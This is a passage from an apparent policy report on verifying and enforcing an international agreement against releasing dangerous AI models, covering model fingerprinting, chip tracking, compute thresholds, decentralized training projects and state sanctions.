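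All these methods need something to compare the suspect file with. If it matches no public model, investigators need fingerprints of the models that companies keep private. An agreement could require developers to deposit these in advance. A profile like the one Chen and colleagues use would be only a few hundred numbers for a large model, and nobody could run the model from it. But an inspector would have to calculate the profile from the real weights, so developers would have to grant access to them.

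### Anonymous, stolen and altered models

When an unnamed account uploads a powerful model, a fingerprint may show that the model is a modified version of a known open model or matches one in the deposit, but it doesn't identify the uploader. If nothing matches, the model's size still narrows the search, since only a few organisations can assemble 29,000 H100s for 100 days. Size becomes less useful as training gets cheaper and the list of suspects grows.

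If a company reports a break-in and its model appears online a week later, a fingerprint can only confirm what the company has already admitted, that the weights are its own. It can't show whether outsiders took them, an employee leaked them or the managers arranged it. Investigators would need server logs, interviews and intelligence to establish that, and the company and its government hold most of this evidence. The treaty could therefore make refusal to share evidence a breach in its own right. It is much easier to prove that a government refused an inspection than that it secretly approved an upload. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that nuclear inspectors can presume a refusal to cooperate indicates a real violation.

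Distillation leaves weaker traces because the new model need not contain any of the old one's weights, so investigators have to compare the models' behaviour. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) proposes a test for whether one model derives from another. The test sends many random prompts to the suspect model and the supposed parent, and checks whether the two agree more often than the suspect agrees with unrelated models.

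For example, a suspect model might choose the same next word as its supposed parent on 45% of 1,000 prompts, while the closest unrelated model does so on 35%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so a 10-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. The gap could still have an innocent explanation, because text from popular models is common online and other developers train on it without meaning to copy anyone. Reliably inferring a model's ancestry remains difficult when investigators can only query it, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025).

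If a distilled model has capabilities the treaty restricts, publishing it is a breach whichever model it was distilled from, so the parties often don't need to prove its origin. They would need to prove distillation only if they had banned it separately, or if they wanted to hold the original model's developer responsible for poor security.

Fine-tuning also means that one person can publish a model and another can make it dangerous. If a French laboratory publishes a model just below the agreed threshold and a hobbyist in Brazil fine-tunes it past the threshold, a fingerprint can probably show which model the hobbyist started from, but not which of them is responsible. The parties could settle this by having testers fine-tune each model with a fixed budget before release. The developer would be responsible for any capability the testers could reach within that budget, and whoever went further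 would be responsible for any capability beyond that.

### Whether the government permitted it

International law has rules for deciding when a private act counts as a government's own. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), a state is responsible for what a firm does on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own. Tolerating a firm's release of restricted AI is usually not enough to make the release the state's act, but it would still break a promise to make reasonable efforts to prevent such releases.

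Licensing records could provide evidence of a breach and who committed it. China's interim registration of AI exports covers even transfers that were already under way when it took effect. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such a system in earlier revisions of the country's export catalogue. If a company registers a release and the ministry doesn't object, the ministry at least knew about it. But Beijing keeps the register, and foreign governments have no right to see it. The rule also leaves unclear what counts as exporting a model. It lists selling the technology abroad, licensing it abroad and passing control of it to a foreign owner, and it lets the ministry add other cases. A treaty would need to cover publication explicitly and give the other parties access to the register.

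Without such records, other governments will draw conclusions from silence, as Webster did about Beijing's view of open releases. This is sensible as political analysis, but silence is weak evidence about a particular upload, which officials may have missed.

### Are open models easier to verify?

Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argue in The Wire China that open-weight models are an unusually promising subject for cooperation between the US and China because researchers anywhere can inspect them and check that they meet a standard. Neither country has to trust the other or build special facilities. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has already tested DeepSeek's models for unsafe behaviour, and a Chinese think tank close to the government has evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

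A closed model is harder to check. A foreign government can send it questions through an API, but cannot see how the company trained the model or whether the company runs a more dangerous version internally. Baker and colleagues point out that examining public products would miss violations involving unreleased systems, such as a hidden one for cyberattacks.

A public model is easy to check, but only after it has been published. That delay would be tolerable in most arms control, because inspectors who find a forbidden missile can have it destroyed, whereas they can only document forbidden capabilities in a public model. Openness is therefore a poor way to enforce a ban on dangerous releases. It is more useful for learning whether the last release was a mistake and for checking standards that a model might fail without causing harm, such as documentation or resistance to simple misuse.

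The parties could run the same tests before publication, but a foreign tester would need to know that the developer had supplied the right model, and the developer would want assurance that the tester could not copy it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest running the tests inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. They doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough to resist a well-resourced government.

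Testing before release also assumes that other governments know the model exists. If a test finds the model too dangerous, ordering the developer to delete it is not enough. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes verified deletion as an unsolved problem, partly because ordinary training creates many copies of the weights across different machines. It concludes that governments wanting to contain a dangerous model should prevent its training. This is why most verification proposals concentrate on chips.

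### Keeping account of the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for verifying international AI agreements. It starts from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break the agreement must be under control, and divides that control into three tasks: keeping known chips from being misused, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones.

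Under one proposal, data centres with known chips would have resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and devices that measure power use and network traffic. Inspectors would also rerun parts of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. If doubts remain, they could switch the chips off and check that they stay off. This is expensive for the data centre's owner but needs no new technology.

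New chips are relatively easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory they need, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. An inspectorate could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

Hidden chips are the weak point in detection. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that facilities remain mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody deliberately hides them, and that detection becomes much less reliable below that. A facility at that threshold draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a fairly small building. A facility a tenth that size has cooling like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one a hundredth that size has no distinctive external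 sign.

The estimate rests mainly on a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. Electricity records also become less useful below about 10 megawatts because there are too many candidates. The paper cites an earlier estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

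Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that this is little evidence. One analysis can show that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but it can't show that detection is impossible below that. Intelligence agencies may do better than outside researchers who rely on public images. The figure can also be too optimistic if a government tries to hide a facility. They say hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out.

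Sales records provide another check. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the facilities for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could reduce the 4.5 million untraced chips to around a million. If the remaining million are roughly as fast as an H100, they could carry out more than 30 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Most of them are probably scattered among small, legitimate owners, so this is an upper limit on what somebody might have hidden, not an estimate.

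### Registries, inspections and location checks

Seven of the eight proposals in that comparison include a registry of chip locations, and seven include on-site inspectors. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because so few factories make chips. Inspectors could immediately start visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Governments would have to let foreigners into some of their most sensitive buildings.

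Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add chip factories to the registry. They want every future AI chip to come with a small secure processor that can prove what the chip has been doing, and they propose taking random devices apart to catch tampering during manufacture. If inspectors examine one device in 1,000 and an attacker has compromised 1,000 of them, the chance of finding at least one is

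1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Some chips could also report their location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method in which a server at a known place sends a signal and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. A chip that replies within four milliseconds is therefore at most 600 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy.

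The US Chip Security Act would require a way to locate exported chips, such as inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements potentially unworkable in March 2026. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this. By mid-November, the Senate was considering whether to add the bill to its annual defence legislation. The bill would help officials find a diverted chip but would not let them disable it. Foster plans a separate proposal under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate.

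Paper records can cover much smaller installations than satellites can. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence for chips going to any data centre that will give companies based in China and certain other countries remote access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres have to investigate who owns or controls their customers. Malaysia's trade minister has also said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Together, these measures would create many of the records that a registry needs, though neither is part of an AI treaty.

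More ambitious technical methods will take longer. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that read network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, but for now they expect that determined governments could get around the hardware layers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) combines much the same measures, including inspections at short notice. The measures that depend on people are closest to ready.

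### Paying people to report violations

A large training run needs many engineers, and any of them could report it. A bill that passed the US Senate in May 2026 would pay people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fine. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, officials would have to begin an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, and employers could not dismiss or harass the person who made it.

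An international scheme to reward whistleblowers would need a source of money other than fines, since a government that has broken a treaty is unlikely to pay a fine that would reward its own citizens for reporting it. The scheme would also need to offer asylum or other protection, because exposing a state project could mean prison. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes are simple to set up, but that their effect is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Such programmes would work best against big training projects and less well against the upload of a finished model, which takes only one person, who may tell nobody.

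### Why a fixed threshold loses force

Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would prohibit training above a compute threshold, and the highest threshold is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues (2025) set the threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) at 10²⁵, and Miotti and colleagues (2025) and Aguirre (2025) at 10²⁷. The table shows how long it would take to reach each threshold, assuming as before that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

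| Limit on training | Time with 10,000 H100s | Time with 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years | 79 years |

The highest compute limit is fairly easy to police. Breaking it within a year would take about 80,000 H100s, well within the range that satellites usually detect. But it would also allow every model that Chinese developers have trained so far, since their largest runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The lowest limit would have prohibited those runs, but a facility too small for satellites to spot could exceed it in a month. Scher and colleagues would therefore monitor groups of chips as small as 16 H100s.

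Any fixed limit also weakens over time because developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, or 29,000 H100s running for 100 days. At the slowest rate, 10,000 H100s would be enough to produce it in 100 days after about one year, and 1,000 would be enough after about three years. At the fastest rate, 10,000 would be enough after about three months, and 1,000 after about ten months.

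Developers in monitored data centres can then train dangerous models while staying under the limit, and others can train them in places that inspectors do not know about. Lowering the limit solves the first problem but greatly increases the number of sites to watch. Training over the internet, without any large site, makes monitoring harder still. Barnett proposes restricting research that makes training more efficient, and checking compliance partly by interviewing researchers. That would intrude on science much more than a ban on publishing certain models, and an agreement that began with the narrow ban might not survive the change.

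Since nobody knows how fast progress will be, a treaty should probably provide for regular revision of its threshold from the start. But each time the parties reopen the threshold, a government that wants to leave the treaty gets a chance to block agreement.

### From a finding to a response

Most of this literature ends once inspectors have found a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten do not specify what should follow detection. Scher and Thiergart leave enforcement aside, as do Baker and colleagues, who compare the division between verification and enforcement to that in nuclear non-proliferation. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether countries comply and reports apparent violations, mainly to the UN Security Council, which decides what to do. An AI agreement could not simply copy this arrangement, because the United States and China could each veto Security Council action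 against themselves.

The parties would also have to agree on how much proof is enough. Requiring near certainty would let most governments escape punishment for releases they secretly permitted, but a low standard might lead to sanctions against a country whose company was the victim of theft. The standard could reasonably vary with the response, so that strong suspicion would justify an inspection or a temporary halt to chip deliveries, while lasting sanctions would require evidence that the government had authorised the release or refused to investigate it.

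## Decentralized training and what it does to monitoring

Most proposals for monitoring AI training assume that a dangerous training run needs a large data centre whose owner a government can inspect. That assumption is weakening because companies now train single models across several data centres, and groups of strangers have trained smaller ones together over ordinary internet connections. The difficulty this creates for an agreement depends mainly on whether anyone is in charge of the run.

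### One operator or many contributors

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that policy discussions often confuse distributed training with decentralized training. In distributed training, a central organization trains one model on hardware at several distant sites. In decentralized training, many independent parties contribute the hardware and no central organization coordinates them.

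Large companies already do distributed training, mostly because of electricity. The biggest training runs drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025 and may need five gigawatts by 2030, which is hard to obtain in one place. Kryś and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as models trained in more than one data centre. The practice is spreading. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers* reports that Cisco and Marvell were developing equipment in late 2026 to connect AI clusters in different regions.

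Distributed training gives inspectors more buildings to visit, but a government can still license the company responsible, fine it or order it to stop. In a decentralized run, each contributor might supply a tiny share of the computing from a different country. No single government could supervise the whole run, and shutting down one contributor would barely slow it.

### Training with only occasional contact

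The usual way to divide training among computers is *data parallelism*. Each computer has a copy of the model and works on different text. After every step, the computers exchange the changes they want to make to the weights and apply the average. This is quick inside a data centre but hopeless over a home internet connection. Epoch AI, in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), works through the case of a model the size of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights. At 32 bits per weight and 60 million bits per second, sending and receiving one update takes

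2 × 671 × 10⁹ × 32 ÷ (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or about eight days. Training would need some 235,000 updates, so it would last about 5,000 years.

*DiLoCo*, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, avoids most of these exchanges. Each site trains its own copy for many steps without contacting the others, then calculates how far its copy has moved from the shared starting point. The sites combine these movements and begin the next round from the result. In a simple version, if θ is the shared starting point and θᵣ is the copy that site r ends up with, the new shared weights are

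θ − α × (average of θ − θᵣ over all sites),

where α sets how far to follow the average. With α = 1, this is just the average of all the copies.

The researchers found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with little loss of quality. In the example above, that would still leave about ten years of communication, so later methods also compress each exchange. A site sends only its largest changes, rounds them coarsely, and records what it left out to add to a later message.

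This works well enough for quite large models. In a run described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, over connections no faster than good home broadband, so their chips were training about 94.5% of the time. The same techniques help companies that link their own data centres. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that, in one comparison for a model with five billion parameters, keeping the chips at two sites busy 95% of the time required a connection of about 198 gigabits per second with ordinary data parallelism and about 3.3 gigabits per second with the newer method.

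With DiLoCo, each participant needs enough memory for the whole model, which excludes most private individuals. *Pipeline parallelism* removes this requirement by giving each participant a few of the model's layers and passing the intermediate results from one participant to the next. Someone with a single gaming computer can then take part, but participants have to communicate constantly, so developers compress the intermediate results heavily.

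Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight under DiLoCo is equivalent to losing a third of the computation. If each further eightfold increase in sites lost another third of what remained, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to produce an equally good model. Nobody has tried DiLoCo with nearly that many sites, so the actual loss could be quite different.

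### The projects so far

The table lists the main public projects that trained a model from scratch. The training compute totals are estimates from the 6 × N × D rule, except for INTELLECT-1's, which comes from Epoch AI.

| Project | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP | Who contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants, up to 14 sites at once |
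| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | Open to anyone with suitable hardware, up to 20 at once |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 chips that the developer rented |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | Open, 330 contributing machines |

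Covenant-72B is the most impressive of these. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, and each needed at least eight B200s, an Nvidia chip newer than the H100. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023, which had trained on almost twice as much text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models' data and training methods differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Consilience scored 24.2% on the same exam, about the same as guessing among the four options. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that people would have enjoyed using a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

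Pluralis-8B is much smaller, but its contributors mostly used consumer graphics cards. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the run lasted 40 days and was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in one place. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run.

Parameter counts make some other projects look larger than they are. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but used roughly 1/700 of the computation. *Orion-100B*, a report by Cruz from the start-up Macrocosmos, calls the run a demonstration and says the company stopped it after two days because of the cost. 0G, another start-up, has tested a training method on a 107-billion-parameter model, but for only 4,000 steps and on a simulated internet connection. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* offers a 110-billion-parameter model for the public to train, but its weights were still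 random in August 2026. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post from BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services, says a trillion-parameter run is also planned.

A decentralized project can also start from a model that someone else has published. The INTELLECT-2 project further trained QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it according to which attempts succeed. More than 800 machines produced the attempts. Reinforcement learning suits training over the internet because the machines can do most of the work without contacting each other. However, Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which the resulting model did slightly worse than QwQ-32B, and they are unsure whether decentralization was the reason.

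### Will decentralized projects catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest runs by leading companies. They were growing much faster, however, at about 20 times a year compared with five. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close after

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 5 years.

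Epoch AI gives five and a half, which would be in 2031.

The 20-fold rate is based on a 600,000-fold increase since 2020, when these projects were tiny. Such growth becomes harder to sustain as projects get bigger. None of the later runs in the table used as much computation as Covenant-72B, so the trend may be slowing, although one large run would return it to the earlier rate.

Epoch AI judges how far the growth could go by comparing AI training with two older networks. One is Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and at that rate a network could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is about 40 times Covenant-72B's total and roughly equal to the largest Chinese training runs so far. But Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation and AI training use computers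 very differently, so a volunteer network of the same size would probably achieve less.

The other comparison is with Bitcoin, whose participants own about $30 billion of equipment. Bitcoin's specialised machines cannot train a language model, so the comparison only shows how much money a decentralized network can attract. Epoch AI calculates that $30 billion would buy a one-gigawatt data centre, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. However, Bitcoin pays its participants directly and took well over a decade to reach this size.

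Epoch AI concludes that assembling the chips is a bigger obstacle to decentralized training than connecting them. Leading companies can afford efficient data centres and have little reason to train over the public internet, so decentralized training will probably stay with small firms that cannot match their spending. Epoch AI therefore doubts that decentralized projects will reach the frontier this decade, but it expects improvements in chips and training methods to keep them from trailing very far behind.

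For an agreement, how far decentralized runs are from its compute threshold matters more than how far they are from the frontier. Covenant-72B used about half of the 10²⁴ FLOP that the strictest proposed treaty would allow, and about 1/210 of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in China's draft export rules. If the compute used in decentralized runs grew 20-fold a year from March 2026, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP around the beginning of 2028, or in mid-2029 if it grew five-fold a year. The compute needed for a given capability is also falling, so a decentralized project might produce a dangerous model before either date.

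### The case that decentralization defeats an agreement

Decentralized training over the internet would make an agreement to control training or release pointless only if four conditions held: contributors could train a dangerous model this way, they had enough chips, governments could not notice the training, and enough people were willing to take part.

The first premise is plausible but unproven. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that training a frontier model across ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Covenant-72B shows that the internet is good enough to train a mid-sized model, at least when every participant has a powerful server. Epoch AI's later article makes an optimistic case that developers can go much further by combining existing techniques, but notes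 that many of these are untested at scale or in combination. None of these projects has yet produced a model with the dangerous capabilities that a release agreement would cover.

Reinforcement learning could provide a shorter route, because a project that improves a published model avoids most of the computation. This is a reason to restrict releases, since the more capable the models that companies publish, the less a decentralized project has to do itself.

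The premise about chips is weaker. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can use computing power to regulate AI, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data centre capacity to train a frontier model, even if they spread the work over many sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent a lot of computing power. Covenant-72B never had more than 20 contributors at once. With eight B200s each, they had the equivalent of about 360 H100s, while a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

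Heim and Pilz were mainly answering fears about distributed training by companies, so their reply doesn't settle the question of training by volunteers. The volunteer project Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak, and a register of data centres would omit most of them. Heim and Pilz's point that linking many sites would require conspicuous construction of fibre-optic cables is also less convincing now that DiLoCo's successors need much less bandwidth. But their main point, that a few identifiable companies own a very large share of the world's computing power, still holds.

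### Secrecy and willing participants

The last two premises conflict. A project that depends on strangers has to advertise, so governments can find it too. Templar, the team behind Covenant-72B, recorded each contribution and its time on a public blockchain. Pluralis-8B had a public dashboard. A project with open membership also cannot easily keep out a government official who signs up to watch. These runs last for weeks or months, so governments would usually have time to respond before the project had a finished model to publish.

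A secret project would have to use people it trusts, and somebody would have to choose, pay and instruct them. The project would therefore have an operator, and would be closer to distributed training by a company or an intelligence service. The main danger would then be that the operator uses sites too small for the monitoring rules to cover. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that existing proposals for registration thresholds leave room for such evasion.

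Some people clearly want to take part in open projects. Contributors supplied more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards to an earlier Pluralis run, which trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters. But those people joined a legal project to train a harmless model. Even Covenant-72B, which paid its contributors, had fewer of them than planned for part of the run, and its developers had to extend the training schedule. A ban would probably deter most contributors who take part for money, and anyone with a valuable server would risk losing it. People who oppose restrictions on principle would be harder to deter, but they probably do not own enough chips between them.

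### Most networks still have someone in charge

Decentralized projects tend to be less decentralized than they claim. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training protocol was fully decentralized yet, though some developers were aiming for that. A network can remain centralized because all updates go through one server, or because one organisation assigns the work and monitors the machines.

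The open projects of 2026 still had central parts like these. In Covenant-72B, software called a validator scored every contribution and selected which ones to use, and the participants exchanged updates through storage from a single company, Cloudflare. Anyone could apply to join Pluralis-8B, but a single program, the Authorizer, admitted each machine and assigned it a part of the model. A court could order the people who run the validator or the Authorizer to turn it off, and order Cloudflare to close the storage accounts.

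A dispute over Covenant-72B gives some idea of how much control one person can have over a decentralized network. The project ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own currency. In April 2026, a month after announcing the model, Covenant AI left the network. Its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre" and said that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves effectively controlled the network, had cut off payments to Covenant's projects, and had withdrawn support for its infrastructure (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). Steeves did not directly address the accusations. Dare had an obvious interest in making them, but if he is right, a government that wanted to stop a training run on Bittensor could approach Steeves.

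Covenant AI's part of the network kept running without the company. Others used it for an open competition to improve a model, which produced Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Removing a developer may therefore interrupt a project without ending it, particularly if the code is public and contributors are still being paid.

Pluralis' approach raises a different problem. Avraham and colleagues say that no participant ever has the full weights, because each holds only one part of the model, and they want to make it impossible to extract the whole. Pluralis' own services saved the state of the run during training, so the company presumably could have assembled the model. If a later project didn't save this state, nobody could publish the weights, but the contributors might still run the model together and let anyone use it. This would be neither an open-weight release nor hosted access in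 the usual sense, since no company could block a dangerous request or close an account. To cover this case, a treaty would need to prohibit making a dangerous model available by any means, not only publishing its weights.

### Closing the gaps in monitoring

MIRI, which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, has changed its proposed treaty in response to these developments. The original version required owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) extends this requirement to any cluster whose chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. Training requires memory for the weights and for a running record of their changes. Chips vary in how much memory they have relative to their computing power, so a limit on computing power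 alone can miss hardware that is useful for training.

Every contributor to Covenant-72B would have had to register under either version, because eight B200s are about as powerful as 18 H100s. Someone with one gaming computer would not, and MIRI set the limits high so that ordinary people wouldn't break them by accident. But the definition also treats chips as one cluster if they are networked to work on the same task, wherever they are. An open run with hundreds of home computers could need to be registered even if no contributor would have to register individually. The treaty would have to specify who registers such a run. The obvious choice is whoever launches it or admits the contributors, since prosecuting hundreds of hobbyists in different countries would be slow and unpopular.

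Registration only works if governments know where the chips are. MIRI proposes that the parties find and track a very large share of existing AI chips as soon as the agreement begins, leaving few for an undeclared project. This would be a huge task, because researchers have located few of the leading chips so far. Kryś and colleagues suggest extending export controls to networking equipment inside servers and to features such as memory speed, which affect how useful a chip is for large-scale training.

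Cloud companies could help detect a training run split among several of them. Each company sees only its own part of the run, so Transformer suggests that governments have the companies exchange information. Kryś and colleagues agree that such runs are hard to detect unless companies do this, but say that rules for checking customers' identities and monitoring their workloads are developing too slowly. Rahman also suggests forensic accounting, which would trace the money behind suspicious hardware purchases.

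MIRI also relies on inspections and whistleblowers. The United States and China could inspect sites at random or on suspicion, and evidence from one site might lead inspectors to the rest of the network. Whistleblowers should be more useful against a large network of secret sites than against one secret data centre, because technicians have to visit every site.

MIRI concludes that these measures together would make it very unlikely that anyone could keep such a project secret. That seems reasonable if governments adopt the whole treaty, but the treaty would require them to track nearly all AI chips and admit foreign inspectors to small sites. An agreement that only restricted the release of models would give its parties few of these powers. They could still watch the public projects and deal with whoever runs them, which would cover every project in the table, but they would have little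 protection against a government that secretly trained a model at many small sites.

Monitoring small clusters also burdens people who pose no danger. Kryś and colleagues note that decentralized training could let data owners train a shared model without handing over their data, and could reduce the concentration of power in a few companies. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay far enough behind the frontier for defences to develop first. Governments could probably check this condition more easily than they could guarantee it, because the developers of open projects usually publish their models' sizes and test scores.

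## Sanctions against states

Once the parties to a release agreement have established that a government broke it, they can respond with *sanctions*. These restrict normal dealings with a country, such as trade, lending or travel, to make its government change its behaviour. A single country can impose sanctions, or the UN Security Council can require every UN member to impose them.

### Punishing an act that nobody can undo

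Most sanctions deter by punishment, though some also work by denial, which makes the prohibited act harder. A tariff on a country's cars is pure punishment, while a ban on selling it AI chips also leaves its developers with less hardware to train their next model.

Most sanctions come with an offer to lift them if the target reverses course. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, for example, the Security Council imposed an embargo to make it withdraw. But a government that has allowed an AI model to be released can't undo the release. The other parties would have to keep their sanctions indefinitely or lift them in exchange for something else, and the offender would know this before it acted.

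Denial avoids the problem because it takes effect before the release. A developer without enough chips cannot train the model, whatever other governments decide later. But while a threat of punishment costs almost nothing as long as it works, denial costs money every year even if nobody cheats, because it requires inspectors and export licences and reduces companies' sales.

Denial also makes punishment more effective. If denial measures stop half of all attempted breaches, the expected gain from an attempt falls by half. The penalty needed to deter it also falls by half, provided that failed attempts carry the same risk of punishment as successful ones. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 and a 27% chance of punishment, the necessary penalty falls from about 37 to about 19.

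Sanctions are most useful for deterring the first release, while the government still has all its trade and foreign access to lose. After a release, they can still help prevent the next one, because AI models improve so quickly that a developer who has published a dangerous model will probably have a better one within a year. The other parties can therefore demand steps the government is still able to take, such as passing a licensing law, admitting inspectors or halting further releases.

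States that have already imposed all their sanctions cannot deter a second release, because it would bring the offender no further penalty. They therefore need to hold some measures back. But a milder response to the first release weakens the original threat, and the first release is the one that makes a new capability available to everyone.

### The measures available

The table lists the main options, roughly from mildest to most severe.

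| Measure | What the target loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off hosted models and cloud services | Use of foreign AI | Users can switch to open-weight models |
| Withholding AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Hardware for future models | Existing chips keep working |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Export income, payments, foreign assets | They hurt the senders' own companies |
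| Secondary sanctions | Business with third countries | They antagonise neutral governments |
| Sabotage or military force | Data centres and chips | Retaliation, possibly war |

Companies can cut off access to hosted AI within hours, but customers who lose it may switch to open-weight models, including the one whose release caused the dispute. Chip restrictions take longer to have an effect, and the United States has already imposed many of them on China. After a trade truce in late 2025, Trump said that the United States would still not sell China Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. China had also barred its largest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI processors. Threatening to withhold chips therefore puts little pressure on China, which already can't buy them and has told its companies not to. The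 United States could regain this leverage by offering to sell China chips if it joins an agreement, since it could then threaten to stop the sales.

Financial sanctions can be large and quick. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. This did not end the war, but it showed other governments that their reserves abroad could also be frozen.

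*Secondary sanctions* penalise third parties for dealing with a sanctioned target. In autumn 2026, Washington sanctioned two Chinese companies over alleged ties to shipping networks that carry oil for Cuba, and Beijing expressed "serious concern", according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). After a prohibited model release, governments could impose secondary sanctions on a broker in a neutral country who kept selling chips to the offending state, if they were willing to risk a dispute with the neutral country as well.

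### Enforcement under a draft superintelligence treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) probably has the most detailed enforcement rules for AI. It is the draft treaty whose rules for small chip clusters were mentioned in the discussion of decentralized training. It aims to stop anyone from building *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It isn't a release agreement, but a release agreement could borrow its procedures.

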